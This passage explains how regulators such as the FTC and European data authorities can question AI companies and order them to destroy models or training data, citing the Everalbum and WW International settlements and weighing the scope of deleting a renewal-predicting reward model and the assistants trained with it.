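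The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it asked seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations.

Regulators can go further and order a company to destroy a model. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo storage app Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as data it had kept from closed accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that authorities may order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data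 or, where proportionate, the model itself.

Such an order would stop a company from paying a fine and keeping a model that sells well. It is easiest to justify for a small reward model built only to predict renewals. Destroying a general model because it learned from some misused chats would take a service away from millions of people, and a court might find that disproportionate. But deleting only the reward model would leave any assistant already trained with it just as persuasive, so the order would have to cover that version of the assistant too. To decide which models to include, the regulator would need to know which data the company had used to train each one, and the labels that Policy Zones attaches to models are one way to record this.
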